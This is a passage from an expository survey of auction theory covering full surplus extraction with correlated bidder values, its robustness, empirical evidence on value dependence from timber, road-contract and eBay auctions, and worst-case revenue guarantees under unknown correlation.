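If the buyer may never lose money, full extraction is impossible in general, but correlation can still be very valuable. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) cites a 2018 result by Fu, Liaw, Lu and Tang that, even under this constraint, a seller with a signal correlated with the buyer's value can earn arbitrarily many times more by keeping the signal private than by making it public.

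McLean and Postlewaite (2003), in *Informational Size and Efficient Auctions*, show that the stakes need not always be large. When each bidder's value depends on the others' information, the payments needed to get the object to the bidder who values it most become arbitrarily small if each bidder is "informationally small". This result is about efficiency and does not imply that small payments are enough to extract the surplus.

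Myerson noticed that his auction has a second equilibrium, in which both bidders always report 10, so the seller pays out 20 and gives the object away. He also gives payments that make honesty the only equilibrium. If both report 100, each pays 100, although only one gets the object; if both report 10, each receives 15. Honest bidders then make no expected profit only if a bidder who alone reports 100 pays nothing and his rival pays 40. Under these payments, a bidder with value 100 whose rival always reports 10 does better by reporting 100 and getting the object free. This removes the bad equilibrium, but bidders who can make side payments to each other can still agree on their reports.

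### A distribution known only approximately

Suppose the seller designs the bet for δ = 0.001, but the values are independent. An honest bidder with value 10 loses about 11 on average by taking part, and a bidder with value 100 gains about 11 by reporting 10. If δ is actually 0.002, everyone takes part and reports honestly, but the seller pays each bidder who reports 10 about 11 on average. Her revenue is about 66, whereas a reserve price of 100 would bring in 74.8. So an error of 0.001 in the probabilities costs her far more than the bet was supposed to gain.

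The seller can also misjudge the values themselves. A seller who extracts the whole surplus charges the winner his full value, so if she has overestimated it even slightly, he refuses to buy. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, give an example and conjecture that an auction designed for one distribution can lose much of its revenue under another arbitrarily close to it.

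*Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) argues that the seller's exact knowledge of the distribution may not be what makes full extraction unrealistic, since a small number of samples from the true distribution can replace it. But the paper leaves open whether finitely many samples are enough when there are infinitely many candidate distributions. A seller who knows only that values are affiliated, or exchangeable, faces infinitely many candidates, including some arbitrarily close to independence. The bidders must also still know the distribution well enough to decide whether to take part.

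In *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018) assume the seller knows only a set of beliefs that each type of bidder might hold. She can still extract the full surplus if these sets satisfy a version of Cremer and McLean's condition, but not if the uncertainty is large enough. In Myerson's example, suppose the seller thinks that a bidder with value 10 and a bidder with value 100 could both put the chance of a low rival at 1/2. At that belief, any bet on the rival's value is worth the same to both bidders, so she cannot use bets to tell them apart.

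### Is full extraction the typical case?

Cremer and McLean's condition holds for almost every distribution if each bidder has a fixed, finite number of possible types. A type includes everything a bidder knows, and Heifetz and Neeman point out that this may be more than his value. Suppose bidders also see private market forecasts. A bidder with value 10 and a strong forecast may then have the same beliefs about his rivals as one with value 100 and a weak forecast. Any bet is worth the same to both, so a seller who keeps the first bidder in the auction has to leave the second a profit. Full extraction therefore requires that a bidder's beliefs reveal his value.

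Heifetz and Neeman then argue that this is exceptional. If a seller finds two distributions plausible, she should also find a mixture of them plausible, where a coin decides which one applies and the bidders know the result. If beliefs fail to reveal values in one plausible distribution, they also fail to do so in every mixture that gives it positive weight. The distributions that allow full extraction then lie on a face of the set of plausible distributions, like one edge of a triangle, and have the infinite-dimensional equivalent of zero volume.

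Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, reach the opposite conclusion with a topological definition of "typical". As Gizatulina and Hellwig explain the argument, distributions with finitely many types come arbitrarily close to every distribution, and almost all of them allow full extraction. An auction designed for one of these distributions, with payments lowered slightly, still extracts nearly the whole surplus on average under any distribution close enough to it. Gizatulina and Hellwig prove the stronger result that the seller extracts nearly the whole surplus from every type.

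These results are consistent, because a set can be large topologically and still have zero volume. Heifetz and Neeman note that every distribution can be approximated arbitrarily closely both by distributions where beliefs reveal values and by distributions where they don't. A seller working from an estimate could therefore never rule out either kind.

The seller cares more about how close is close enough. In the example with δ = 0.001, if she pays each bidder 1 to take part, bidders with value 10 still take part only if her error in δ is below about 0.00009. Gizatulina and Hellwig agree with Heifetz and Neeman that full extraction is unlikely in practice, but their reason is that the seller doesn't know the bidders' beliefs. Brooks and Du (2021) also doubt that a seller would know exactly how information is correlated, and add that the optimal mechanism may be too complicated for bidders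 to use.

### Auctions in which no honest bidder loses

A seller who promises that honest bidders will never lose money cannot use the bets. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2013), in *Optimal and Near-Optimal Mechanism Design with Interdependent Values*, study the mechanisms that remain, which they call ex post. In these, a bidder who later learned everyone else's information would not regret taking part or reporting honestly. When bidders know their own values, these are the dominant-strategy mechanisms of robust auction design.

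Once the rivals' bids v₋ᵢ are fixed, such a mechanism amounts to offering bidder i a price, possibly a random one. As in Bulow and Klemperer's proof for dependent values, the seller can then work with his marginal revenue given those bids,

φᵢ(vᵢ | v₋ᵢ) = vᵢ − (1 − Fᵢ(vᵢ | v₋ᵢ)) / fᵢ(vᵢ | v₋ᵢ),

where Fᵢ and fᵢ are the distribution and density of his value given the others. Expected revenue is again the winner's average φ, provided a bidder with value 0 makes no profit, so the seller would like to sell to the bidder with the highest φ, and to keep the object if every φ is negative.

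This works only if a bidder never loses the object by raising his bid. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen assume regularity, meaning that φᵢ rises with vᵢ. Under affiliation, a higher vᵢ makes higher values of vⱼ relatively more likely for every other bidder j, so (1 − Fⱼ)/fⱼ does not fall and φⱼ does not rise.

If the distribution is also symmetric, the bidder with the highest value has the highest φ. To see why, let vᵢ ≥ vⱼ and swap the two values. Lowering bidder i's value to vⱼ cannot raise his φ, by regularity, and raising bidder j's value to vᵢ cannot raise it either, by affiliation. By symmetry, bidder i's φ after the swap equals bidder j's φ before it, so bidder j's original φ is no higher than bidder i's. The seller therefore sells to the highest bidder, at the larger of the second-highest value and the lowest value at which the highest bidder's φ is not negative.

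The English auction with a final offer, from Bulow and Klemperer's comparison, does this because the final offer serves as the reserve. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen prove that no ex post mechanism earns more under affiliation, regularity and symmetry. Their theorem builds on Segal's work on selling several units, Vohra's work on optimal auctions when the φ have the right ordering, and Lopomo's 2000 result on the English auction in Milgrom and Weber's model. Lopomo's result needs additional assumptions.

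Without such assumptions, finding the best deterministic ex post mechanism for an arbitrary joint distribution is NP-hard with three or more bidders, so there is probably no fast general method. Ronen's "lookahead" auction of 2001 offers the item only to the highest bidder, at the revenue-maximizing price given the other bids, and always earns at least a constant fraction of the optimal revenue.

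In the example with density 1 + (2v₁ − 1)(2v₂ − 1)/4, the optimal reserve rises from 0.465 to 0.5 as the value at which the rival drops out rises from 0 to 1/2. If he drops out above 1/2, his value sets the price. This auction earns about 0.413, well below the 0.592 that the seller could get by adding fees to a second-price auction. Always using a reserve of 1/2, the best one for independent values, lowers her revenue by less than 0.001, so she hardly needs to know the dependence between the values to set the reserve.

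## What bidding data show about dependence, 2000 to today

A seller who prepares only for affiliated distributions, or only for mixtures of i.i.d. values, assumes that her bidders' values have that form. Since about 2000, economists have used records of past auctions to estimate how bidders' values depend on one another. The records contain bids, not values, so every estimate relies on a theory of how bidders behave.

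### Values behind sealed bids

In a first-price auction, an analyst can run Milgrom and Weber's bid equation backwards. Assume that bidders know their own values. Let G(b | b) be the probability that every rival bids below b, and g(b | b) the density of the highest rival bid at b, in both cases given that the bidder himself bids b. His value must then be

v = b + G(b | b) / g(b | b).

With enough auctions, the analyst can estimate every term on the right side of the formula from the bids. In the earlier example, a bidder with value x bids 2x/3 and the ratio G/g is x/3, so the formula gives x.

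Quint (2023), in *Recurring Themes in Auction Theory and Mechanism Design*, explains the method that Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong published in 2000 for estimating independent values from bids. Li, Perrigne and Vuong (2002), in *Structural Estimation of the Affiliated Private Value Auction Model*, extended it to affiliated private values. They convert each bid into a value and estimate the joint distribution of the converted values. Their illustration uses simulated bids, so it gives no evidence about real bidders. De Castro and Paarsch (2010), in *Testing affiliation in private-values models of first-price auctions using grid distributions*, add that the method does not force the estimated values to be affiliated, so the observed bids need not be an equilibrium of the estimated model.

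The method also cannot test whether bidders know their own values. A first-price bidder with signal x bids as if his value were w(x, x), and de Castro and Paarsch cite a 1996 result by Laffont and Vuong that any model with affiliated signals produces the same bids as some model with affiliated private values. Nearly all empirical work on dependent values therefore assumes that the values are private.

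Bids can fall as the number of bidders grows under either common or private values, so a fall doesn't show which kind bidders have. With common values, bids can fall because the winner's curse gets worse with more rivals. Pinkse and Tan's result, mentioned earlier, is that they can fall with private values too. Suppose a bidder with value 1 is choosing between bids of 0.5 and 0.6. In a weak market, either bid wins. In a strong market, which is equally likely, 0.5 always loses and each rival independently bids below 0.6 with probability 1/2. Against one rival, a bid of 0.6 wins with probability 3/4 and earns 0.30 on average, compared with 0.25 for the lower bid. Against three rivals, it wins with probability 9/16 and earns 0.225, so 0.5 is better. The higher bid helps only in a strong market, and with three rivals it seldom wins there. If the rivals' bids were independent, extra rivals could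 never weaken the case for bidding higher.

### A component that all bidders share

Li, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Conditionally independent private information in OCS wildcat auctions*, study US offshore oil leases. They model each bidder's information as the product of two independent components, one common to all bidders on a tract and one specific to the bidder. Their general model includes private values and a pure common value as extreme cases. They treat values as private in their application, although drilling rights are the textbook case of a common value.

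Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The covariance between two bidders' log values is then the variance of the common component's logarithm, and the rest of each log value's variance comes from the individual component. By a 1967 theorem of Kotlarski, the joint distribution of two such sums determines the whole distribution of each component, up to a choice of units.

These models are mixtures of i.i.d. values, with the common component as the hidden state, but the values need not be affiliated. De Castro and Paarsch note that when the common and individual components are added, affiliation depends on the individual component having a log-concave density, which cannot have two separate peaks. Suppose a job costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, depending on the site, plus 3 for any firm without equipment nearby, and each firm independently lacks it with probability 1/2. Two firms'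 costs can be (0, 3) or (1, 1), so affiliation would require the componentwise minimum, (0, 1), to be possible too. It is not, because both firms face the same site cost, so the costs are not affiliated even though their correlation is 0.1.

Krasnokutskaya (2011), in *Identification and Estimation of Auction Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, applied the product model to Michigan highway contracts, which go to the lowest bidder. The common component covers features of the job that all bidders see but the analyst doesn't. She estimated that private information accounts for 34% of the variation in bidders' costs. Her 2004 draft, *Identification and Estimation in Highway Procurement Auctions Under Unobserved Auction Heterogeneity*, put the private share at 25%. The split is therefore sensitive to the estimation, but the common component accounts for most of the variation in both versions.

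Hernández, Quint and Turansick (2020) find in *Estimation in English Auctions with Unobserved Heterogeneity* that ignoring the common component would have more than doubled the estimated markups. An analyst who mistakes differences between jobs for differences between firms will overestimate how much rivals' costs vary, and therefore how far above its own cost a firm can bid.

In Krasnokutskaya's model the firms know the common component, so they regard one another's remaining costs as independent. In a first-price auction, they would bid differently if they did not know it. Quint points out that this knowledge does not affect bids in an ascending auction with private values. The same is true of a second-price auction. In either format, a seller who cannot see the common component faces the same mixture whether or not the bidders can see it.

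### Testing affiliation on a grid

De Castro and Paarsch tested affiliation, without assuming a common component, on 278 Michigan road-resurfacing auctions with three bidders each. They could test the bids directly because equilibrium bids rise with costs and increasing functions preserve affiliation. To adjust for the size of the job, they regressed the log of each bid on the log of the state engineer's cost estimate, which explained about 97% of the variation. They rescaled the residuals to lie between 0 and 1, sorted them into a few levels, and counted how often each combination of levels occurred. They then compared the best-fitting symmetric distribution with the best-fitting one that is both symmetric and affiliated.

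The paper calls the two-level result inconclusive, but the entire loss of fit, 2.38 points of log-likelihood, came from imposing symmetry. Requiring affiliation as well did not reduce the fit further, because the best-fitting symmetric distribution was already affiliated. With three bidders and two levels, every exchangeable, affiliated distribution is also a mixture of i.i.d. values, so data on this grid could not have distinguished symmetric affiliation from a mixture of i.i.d. values.

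With three levels, separated at 0.4 and 0.6, affiliation imposes nine inequalities. Imposing them lowered the log-likelihood of the symmetric fit only from −715.72 to −716.49, and affiliation was not rejected. Independence fits far worse, with a log-likelihood of −784.67. Twice the gap between independence and the symmetric fit is about 138, and a standard test would reject independence at anything above about 14.

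This is good evidence of strong positive dependence and weaker evidence of affiliation. De Castro proved that a continuous symmetric density is affiliated exactly when its version on every such grid is affiliated. One coarse grid can therefore refute affiliation but cannot establish it, and with 278 auctions a fine grid would leave most cells empty. De Castro and Paarsch also warn that they observed only the engineer's estimate for each job. If the firms knew more about each job, as Krasnokutskaya assumes for the same state's highway contracts, the dependence could come largely from that shared knowledge.

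The other tests they describe add little. Li and Zhang looked at firms' decisions to enter Oregon timber auctions and found only a small degree of affiliation, perhaps because a yes-or-no decision contains less information than a bid. Brendstrup and Paarsch found weak evidence against affiliation in sequential English auctions, but they tested one bidder's values for two different objects, not the values of different bidders. Jun, Pinkse and Wan developed a test for continuous data that needs no grid, though it doesn't show which model to use if affiliation is rejected.

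### Is affiliation too narrow?

Luciano de Castro argued in 2007 that economists had read too much into the informal description of affiliation, which many weaker conditions also fit. He showed that affiliated distributions are a small set among all distributions, topologically and in measure. Affiliation requires more inequalities to hold as bidders or value levels are added, and a distribution that violates any one of them is not affiliated. He also showed that a first-price auction with private values has a unique equilibrium in increasing bids under a weaker condition, but the linkage principle still needs affiliation.

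Affiliation can be plausible even though few distributions satisfy it. Far fewer satisfy independence, and real values do not come from a distribution picked at random. A shared market condition that makes higher values relatively more likely for every bidder produces affiliation automatically, and de Castro and Paarsch's road-contract data fit affiliation well.

The topological argument also matters less for a seller who uses a second-price auction. If two values are independent and uniform, raising their joint density very slightly near (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) makes them no longer affiliated. But if the true density is within 0.01 of an affiliated one everywhere, her expected regret differs by at most 0.01 between the two, for the same reason as with a distribution close to a mixture. De Castro's criticism matters more when the true distribution is far from affiliated, as with the two-peaked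 costs above, and whether that is the case is an empirical question about each market.

### What ascending auctions leave hidden

In an ascending auction, bidding stops when the second-highest bidder gives up, so nobody learns the winner's value. If values are independent with marginal distribution F, an analyst can still recover F from sale prices. The analyst first uses the prices to estimate Pₙ(r), the probability that the second-highest of n values is at most r. Under independence, Pₙ(r) equals nF(r)ⁿ⁻¹ − (n − 1)F(r)ⁿ, and each value of Pₙ(r) corresponds to exactly one F(r), denoted φₙ(Pₙ).

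If values may be dependent, prices no longer determine the joint distribution. Aradillas-López, Gandhi and Quint (2013), in *Identification and Inference in Ascending Auctions With Correlated Private Values*, showed that the seller can still learn much of what she needs to set a reserve. Let Hₙ(r) be the probability that the highest value is at most r, in which case a reserve of r leaves the object unsold. If the object is worth nothing to the seller, her expected revenue is

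E[max(v⁽²⁾, r)] − r Hₙ(r).

Prices give the first term, so only Hₙ is missing. With auctions of a single size, all that is known is

[φₙ(Pₙ)]ⁿ ≤ Hₙ ≤ Pₙ.

Independent values give the lower limit on Hₙ, and identical values give the upper limit. In a mixture, Hₙ is a convex function of Pₙ within each state, so averaging over states can only raise Hₙ above the independent level. *Unobserved correlation in private-value ascending auctions* (Quint, 2008) derived revenue bounds for symmetric, affiliated values, and the same limits on Hₙ apply to such values. Exchangeability alone does not guarantee the lower limit. If one of two bidders, chosen at random, has value 1 and the other has value 0, the price is always 0 and the lower limit is 1 for any r below 1, but H₂(r) is 0.

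These limits are too far apart to guide the seller. Suppose prices in two-bidder auctions have the same distribution as they would with independent uniform values, so average revenue is 1/3. Then H₂(1/2) could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, and a reserve of 1/2 could raise average revenue to 5/12 or cut it to 1/6.

### Comparing auctions of different sizes

Aradillas-López and colleagues narrowed the range by comparing auctions with different numbers of bidders. Take an auction with n + 1 bidders and remove one at random. With probability 1/(n + 1) the highest bidder leaves, and the highest remaining value is the original second-highest. Otherwise the highest value stays. If larger auctions tend to attract bidders with higher values, or if values do not depend on auction size, it follows that

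Hₙ(r) ≥ Pₙ₊₁(r)/(n + 1) + n Hₙ₊₁(r)/(n + 1).

When values do not depend on auction size, this is an equality. Applying it repeatedly up to the largest auctions in the data, with M bidders, gives

Hₙ(r) = Σ n Pₘ(r)/((m − 1)m) + (n/M) H_M(r),

where the sum runs over m from n + 1 to M. Prices reveal every term except the last. The earlier limits for a single size put H_M between [φ_M(P_M)]ᴹ and P_M, which gives the lower and upper bounds on Hₙ in the paper's supplement. Substituting the lower bound on Hₙ into the revenue formula gives an upper bound on revenue, and the other way round.

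In the uniform example, adding prices from three-bidder auctions narrows H₂(1/2) to between 1/4 and 1/2, so revenue with a reserve of 1/2 is between 0.292 and 0.417. Using prices from auctions of every size up to eleven bidders narrows H₂(1/2) to between 0.250 and 0.251. This range is so narrow because the unknown last term has weight 2/11 and, with eleven bidders, the chance that at least ten values fall below 1/2 is tiny.

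If better objects attract more bidders, only the inequality holds. The lower bound on Hₙ and the upper bound on revenue remain valid, but the other two bounds do not.

### Timber, cars and the seller's own information

The published application covers 1,113 US Forest Service auctions of logging rights in the Oregon region, with 2 to 11 bidders. Aradillas-López and colleagues chose sales where private values were plausible. Bidders paid per unit harvested, so they did not have to guess the total volume, and short contracts limited resale. After controlling for many tract characteristics, they found that values were correlated, and that expected profit, the best reserve price and bidders' surplus were all substantially lower than estimates that assume independence.

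The 2010 draft *Identification and Testing in Ascending Auctions with Unobserved Heterogeneity* used 2,036 timber auctions and controlled only for the government's appraisal. For a typical tract with three bidders and an appraisal of 56, independence implies that a reserve of around 100 would raise revenue slightly. The draft's bounds, which don't assume independence, show no such gain. Quint sees correlation as one reason real reserve prices are so low, along with others such as the risk of deterring bidders.

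The draft also tests how fast prices rise as bidders are added. Under independence, φₙ(Pₙ) is the same for every n. In a mixture whose states are unrelated to auction size, φₙ(Pₙ) never falls as n grows, so prices rise no faster than under independence. The timber prices rose more slowly than independence predicts. The test statistic against independence was 11.9, well above the 5% critical value of 1.64, and the prices did not depart significantly from the mixture model.

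Hernández and colleagues take a similar approach to 15,000 vehicle sales on eBay. They assume the logarithm of a value is the sum of a common and an individual component, and use "prime time" closing hours as a source of variation in the number of bidders. Observable features explain 83% of the variation in log prices, unobserved common features 11% and individual tastes 6%. Assuming independence would have made the estimate of buyers' surplus 260% too high.

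How much dependence remains also varies with what the analyst can observe. Quint describes a 2020 study by Bodoh-Creed, Boehnke and Hickman of eBay listings in 14 product categories. Ordinary regressions on a standard dataset explained at most 15% of the price dispersion, but a machine-learning model given the full listings explained 48%. A seller who reads the listings as closely as buyers do therefore faces less dependence than one who relies on a few recorded features.

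### Could values be negatively dependent?

Negative dependence could arise if three contractors rely on the same two free crews, so that low costs for two firms mean a high cost for the third. Common-component models cannot detect it because they force the covariance between bidders to be non-negative. De Castro and Paarsch's grid allowed for negative dependence, but they found no sign of it in the road contracts.

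Timber prices rose more slowly with the number of bidders than independence predicts, whereas negative dependence can make prices rise faster. For example, suppose exactly two of three bidders have value 1 and the other has 0. The price is always 1 when all three attend, but only a third of the time when one of them, chosen at random, stays away. If values were independent and two bidders gave a price of 1 a third of the time, three bidders would give it about 62% of the time.

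That result describes dependence pooled across tracts that differ in ways the analyst cannot see. Bidders' values for any one tract could still be negatively dependent if the differences between tracts were large enough to outweigh that negative dependence in the pooled data. The pooled dependence matters to a seller who cannot see those differences, but a seller who inspects each tract before setting a reserve could face negative dependence.

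## First worst-case guarantees and unknown correlation, 2003 to 2026

Even when a seller has a fair idea of how high her bidders' values usually are, bidding data leave her unsure how those values depend on one another. From about 2000, auction theorists worked out how much revenue such a seller can count on. Some considered the worst case over all joint distributions with at least a given average value. Others fixed each bidder's marginal distribution and considered the worst case over only the correlation between values.

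### A floor on the share of the highest value

Neeman (2003), in *The effectiveness of English auctions*, measured an auction's performance by the ratio of its expected revenue to the expected highest value. In his model, each of n bidders has a private value between 0 and 1 with a mean of at least α. With private values the English and second-price auctions earn the same, so his results apply to both.

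If the values may depend on one another in any way and the seller sets no reserve, the lowest possible ratio is

max{(nα − 1)/(n − 1), 0}.

To see why, note that the highest value is at most 1 and each of the other n − 1 values is at most v⁽²⁾, so

v₁ + … + vₙ ≤ 1 + (n − 1)v⁽²⁾.

Taking averages gives E[v⁽²⁾] ≥ (nα − 1)/(n − 1), and since the expected highest value is at most 1, the ratio is also at least this large. The bound holds with equality when one bidder, picked at random, has value 1 and the others have (nα − 1)/(n − 1). With 12 bidders and a mean of 0.6, the others have 0.564, so the seller collects 56.4% of the highest value. If nα is below 1, the seller earns nothing in the worst case, where one random bidder has value 1 with probability nα and all other values are 0.

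This distribution is exchangeable, so a seller who assumes only symmetry has no better guarantee than one who assumes nothing. It is neither affiliated nor a mixture of i.i.d. values. Adding bidders doesn't help much, since the ratio approaches α rather than 1 as n grows because only one bidder is ever serious.

Neeman's second class consists of mixtures of i.i.d. values. In this class, the worst ratio for 12 bidders with mean value 0.6 is 80.1%, and it rises only to about 82.5% as more bidders are added.

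### Why mixing does not lower the ratio

Neeman proved that in the worst mixture each state needs at most three possible values: 0, some number b, and 1. His computations led him to conjecture that a single i.i.d. distribution does as badly as any mixture when there is no reserve. This conjecture has a short proof.

If all bidders draw from F, the expected values of v⁽¹⁾ and v⁽²⁾ are integrals of expressions in F(x), and for any number ρ

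E[v⁽²⁾] − ρE[v⁽¹⁾] = ∫₀¹ h(F(x)) dx, where h(u) = 1 − ρ − nuⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1 + ρ)uⁿ.

The ratio is at least ρ exactly when this integral is not negative. With three or more bidders, h starts at 1 − ρ, is concave at first and then convex, and ends at 0 when u = 1. Let ĥ be the highest convex function that never exceeds h. It follows a straight line from the starting point until the line touches h at t, and equals h from there on.

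In a mixture, the state determines F. Averaged over states and over x, F(x) equals one minus the mean value, or 1 − α if the mean is exactly α. (A higher mean only raises the worst ratio.) A convex function's average is at least its value at the average, so every mixture satisfies

E[v⁽²⁾] − ρE[v⁽¹⁾] ≥ ĥ(1 − α).

An i.i.d. distribution F attains this bound. If 1 − α is below t, F equals 0 up to b and t from b to 1, with b set so that the mean is α. Since h and ĥ agree at both 0 and t, the integral of h(F(x)) equals ĥ(1 − α). If 1 − α is at least t, F equals 1 − α from 0 to 1, so every value is 0 or 1. This holds for every ρ, so the worst ratio over mixtures equals the worst ratio over i.i.d. distributions.

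The touching point is t = n(n − 2)/[(n − 1)(n − 1 + ρ)]. With 12 bidders and a mean value of α = 0.6, each bidder independently has a value of about 0.567 with probability 0.924 and a value of 1 otherwise. The highest value averages 0.832 and the second-highest 0.666. With two bidders t is 0, so the worst-case values are always 0 or 1, and the ratio of the average second-highest value to the average highest value is α/(2 − α). At α = 0.6 this ratio is 0.43, compared with 0.2 under arbitrary dependence.

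With many bidders, b approaches α, and the number of bidders with value 1 approaches a Poisson distribution whose mean is the worst ratio ρ. This ratio approaches the solution of ρ = 1 − (1 − α)e^(−ρ), which is 0.825 for α = 0.6. The limit is below 1 whenever α is, although Neeman thought his computed ratios, such as 0.814 for 25 bidders, suggested a limit of 1.

The abstract of an earlier version, Neeman's *The Effectiveness of Simple Auctions*, gave "almost 85%" for mixtures in the 12-bidder case and 99% for i.i.d. values. Both figures are too high, because the two-point distribution above is i.i.d. and has a ratio of 80.1%.

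### What a reserve adds

Neeman compared three kinds of seller. One sets no reserve, one chooses a reserve knowing only n and α, and one knows the distribution and chooses the best reserve for it. For 12 bidders with mean 0.6 the worst ratios are:

| Reserve | Any dependence | Mixtures of i.i.d. values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.801 |
| Chosen from n and α alone | 0.564 | 0.801 |
| Best for the distribution | 0.643 | between 0.801 and 0.840 |

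Under arbitrary dependence, a reserve chosen from the number of bidders n and the mean value α alone helps only when α is below (1 + √(4n − 3))/(2n). This threshold is 0.58 for four bidders and 0.32 for twelve. With four bidders and a mean of 0.3, the reserve raises the worst-case ratio from 0.067 to 0.168. The worst-case distribution for a reserve r puts every value just below r, except that one random bidder sometimes has value 1.

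For mixtures, Neeman found numerically that such a reserve never helps. In the 12-bidder case, a reserve of up to 0.567 changes nothing under the worst distribution. If the reserve is between 0.567 and 0.6, Nature can draw each value independently, either just below the reserve or equal to 1, keeping the mean at 0.6. The object then goes unsold at least 39% of the time, and the ratio is at most 0.73. If the reserve is above 0.6, Nature makes every value 0.6 and the object never sells.

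A seller who knows the distribution can do better, so Nature needs a distribution that makes every reserve equally good. Under arbitrary dependence, it picks one bidder at random and draws his value from the equal-revenue distribution, which has F(v) = 1 − ε/v below 1 and an atom of size ε at 1. All other bidders have the value ε. The seller earns ε without a reserve, and she also earns ε on average with any reserve r between ε and 1, because she sells with probability ε/r. Each bidder's mean value is α when ε(1 − ln(ε)/n) = α, which gives ε = 0.573 in the 12-bidder case.

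Neeman could not find the exact worst case for mixtures with the best reserve. The upper limit of 0.840 comes from i.i.d. distributions that satisfy a regularity condition. The best reserve can raise the ratio a great deal when values are low. Under the distributions that are worst for 12 bidders with no reserve, it raises the ratio from 0.324 to 0.896 when the mean is 0.1, but only from 0.738 to 0.753 when the mean is 0.5.

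Posting one price for all bidders does much worse. Even if the seller knows the distribution, Nature can give all bidders the same value, drawn from an equal-revenue distribution. The ratio is then 0.42 for a mean of 0.6, however many bidders there are. An English auction would collect the whole value here. These values are both affiliated and a mixture of i.i.d. values, so neither assumption rules this case out.

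### Posted prices when the marginals are known

A seller with records of individual bidders may know the marginal distribution of each bidder's value well but have seldom seen the same bidders together. In 2017 Carroll studied a seller who knows the distribution of a buyer's value for each of several goods but not how those values are correlated. The same approach applies to one good and several bidders. The worst-case joint distribution must match the known marginals, which limits how low revenue can fall, so the seller can compare mechanisms by the revenue they guarantee.

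In 2019 Bei, Gravin and colleagues, in *Correlation-Robust Analysis of Single Item Auction*, compared simple auctions with the best that any dominant-strategy mechanism can guarantee. They computed the best mechanism for a few small examples and found no simple pattern. A sequence of posted prices can always guarantee at least 1/4.78 (about 21%) of the best guarantee. The seller approaches the bidders one at a time, offers each an individual price, and sells to the first who accepts.

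When the prices p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … never rise along the sequence, the worst correlation is the most positive one, in which every bidder's value lies at the same percentile of his own distribution. Setting pₙ₊₁ = 0, the seller's expected revenue is the sum over i of

(pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁) × P(at least one of the first i bidders would accept).

The probability that at least one of those i bidders accepts is no lower than the highest of their individual acceptance probabilities. When all values lie at the same percentile of their own distributions, the bidder most likely to accept does so whenever any of the others would, so the probability equals this minimum for every i at once.

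If all bidders have the same marginal and there are more bidders than possible values, posted prices are optimal. Suppose the possible values are 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The seller asks the first bidder for 1, the second for 0.5 and every later one for 0.2. In the worst case all values are equal and she sells at that value, so her average revenue is the average value of one bidder. No mechanism can guarantee more, because the values might all be equal. With fewer bidders, suitable posted prices still guarantee at least (n − 1)/n of the revenue that any second-price auction with a common reserve guarantees, where n is the number of bidders.

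### Second-price auctions when the marginals are known

He and Li (2020), in *Correlation-Robust Auction Design*, published in a journal in 2022, found the worst correlation for second-price auctions whose bidders all have the same marginal F. Without a reserve, their result follows from a refinement of the inequality behind Neeman's bound. For any number c,

min(v₁, c) + … + min(vₙ, c) ≤ c + (n − 1)v⁽²⁾.

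The average of the left side depends only on the marginals, so the inequality bounds revenue from below under every correlation. The bound is highest when c is the value that a bidder exceeds with probability 1/n. Equality then requires one bidder to be above c and all the others to share a single value below it. One joint distribution that achieves this picks a bidder at random, draws his value from the top 1/n of F, and gives all the others one shared value drawn from the rest of F.

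With uniform marginals, the auction without a reserve guarantees expected revenue of (n − 1)/(2n), which is 75% of the average value with four bidders and 90% with ten. For every marginal on [0, 1], the guarantee is within 1/n of the average value, so this auction is asymptotically the best dominant-strategy mechanism. An auction with a fixed positive reserve is not asymptotically the best, because nobody bids when all bidders have the same value below the reserve. With uniform marginals and a reserve of 1/2, expected revenue is only 3/8 when all bidders have equal values, however many bidders there are.

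Restricting Nature to mixtures of i.i.d. values helps the seller here, but with three or more bidders the worst mixture isn't itself i.i.d. The worst case follows from the argument that proved Neeman's conjecture, except that Nature needs a hidden state because the marginal is fixed. The state selects a base value from the bottom part of F. Each bidder has this base value with probability t = n(n − 2)/(n − 1)² and otherwise has an independent draw from the top part. With four bidders, t is 8/9, so the values are usually all equal, and occasionally a bidder has a higher one. With two bidders, t is 0, so independent values are the worst case.

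These are the lowest revenues for uniform marginals:

| Auction and Nature's options | 2 bidders | 4 bidders | 10 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve, any correlation | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| No reserve, mixtures | 0.333 | 0.475 | 0.497 |
| Best fixed reserve, any correlation | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.455 |
| Best random reserve, any correlation | 0.375 | 0.438 | 0.475 |
| No reserve, independent values | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.818 |

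No dominant-strategy mechanism can guarantee more than 0.5 in the first four rows, because equal values are possible in each. With ten bidders, the guarantee under the mixture assumption is almost 0.5, but still far below the revenue from independent values.

The best fixed reserve for uniform marginals is 1/(n + 1). Under the worst correlation for that reserve, either every value exceeds it or none does, so the winner never pays the reserve. When every value exceeds it, one bidder is strong and the others tie, as before. For any marginal on [0, 1], the best fixed reserve is below 1/n, much lower than the optimal reserves for independent values.

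A random reserve guarantees more revenue than a fixed one because Nature must choose a single correlation against all the possible reserves. With two uniform bidders, the best random reserve is uniform between 0 and 3/4. The worst-case correlation makes the two values equal with probability 1/2. Otherwise, one value lies above 3/4 and the other is drawn independently from below 3/4. Every reserve from 0 to 3/4 earns 3/8 against this correlation, so the seller cannot do better.

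### Optimal auctions for two bidders

Second-price auctions are a small class, and another mechanism might guarantee more. Zhang (2020), in *Correlation-Robust Optimal Auctions*, showed that with two bidders and under certain conditions on the marginal, no dominant-strategy mechanism guarantees more than a second-price auction with a reserve drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

If the values are v₁ > v₂, the reserve is below v₂ with probability v₂, and the price is then v₂. If it lies between the two values, the winner pays the reserve. Expected revenue is

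v₂ × v₂ + ∫ r dr (from v₂ to v₁) = (v₁² + v₂²)/2.

Each bidder contributes a separate term, so the average is E[v²] under every correlation with the given marginals, and Nature cannot lower it.

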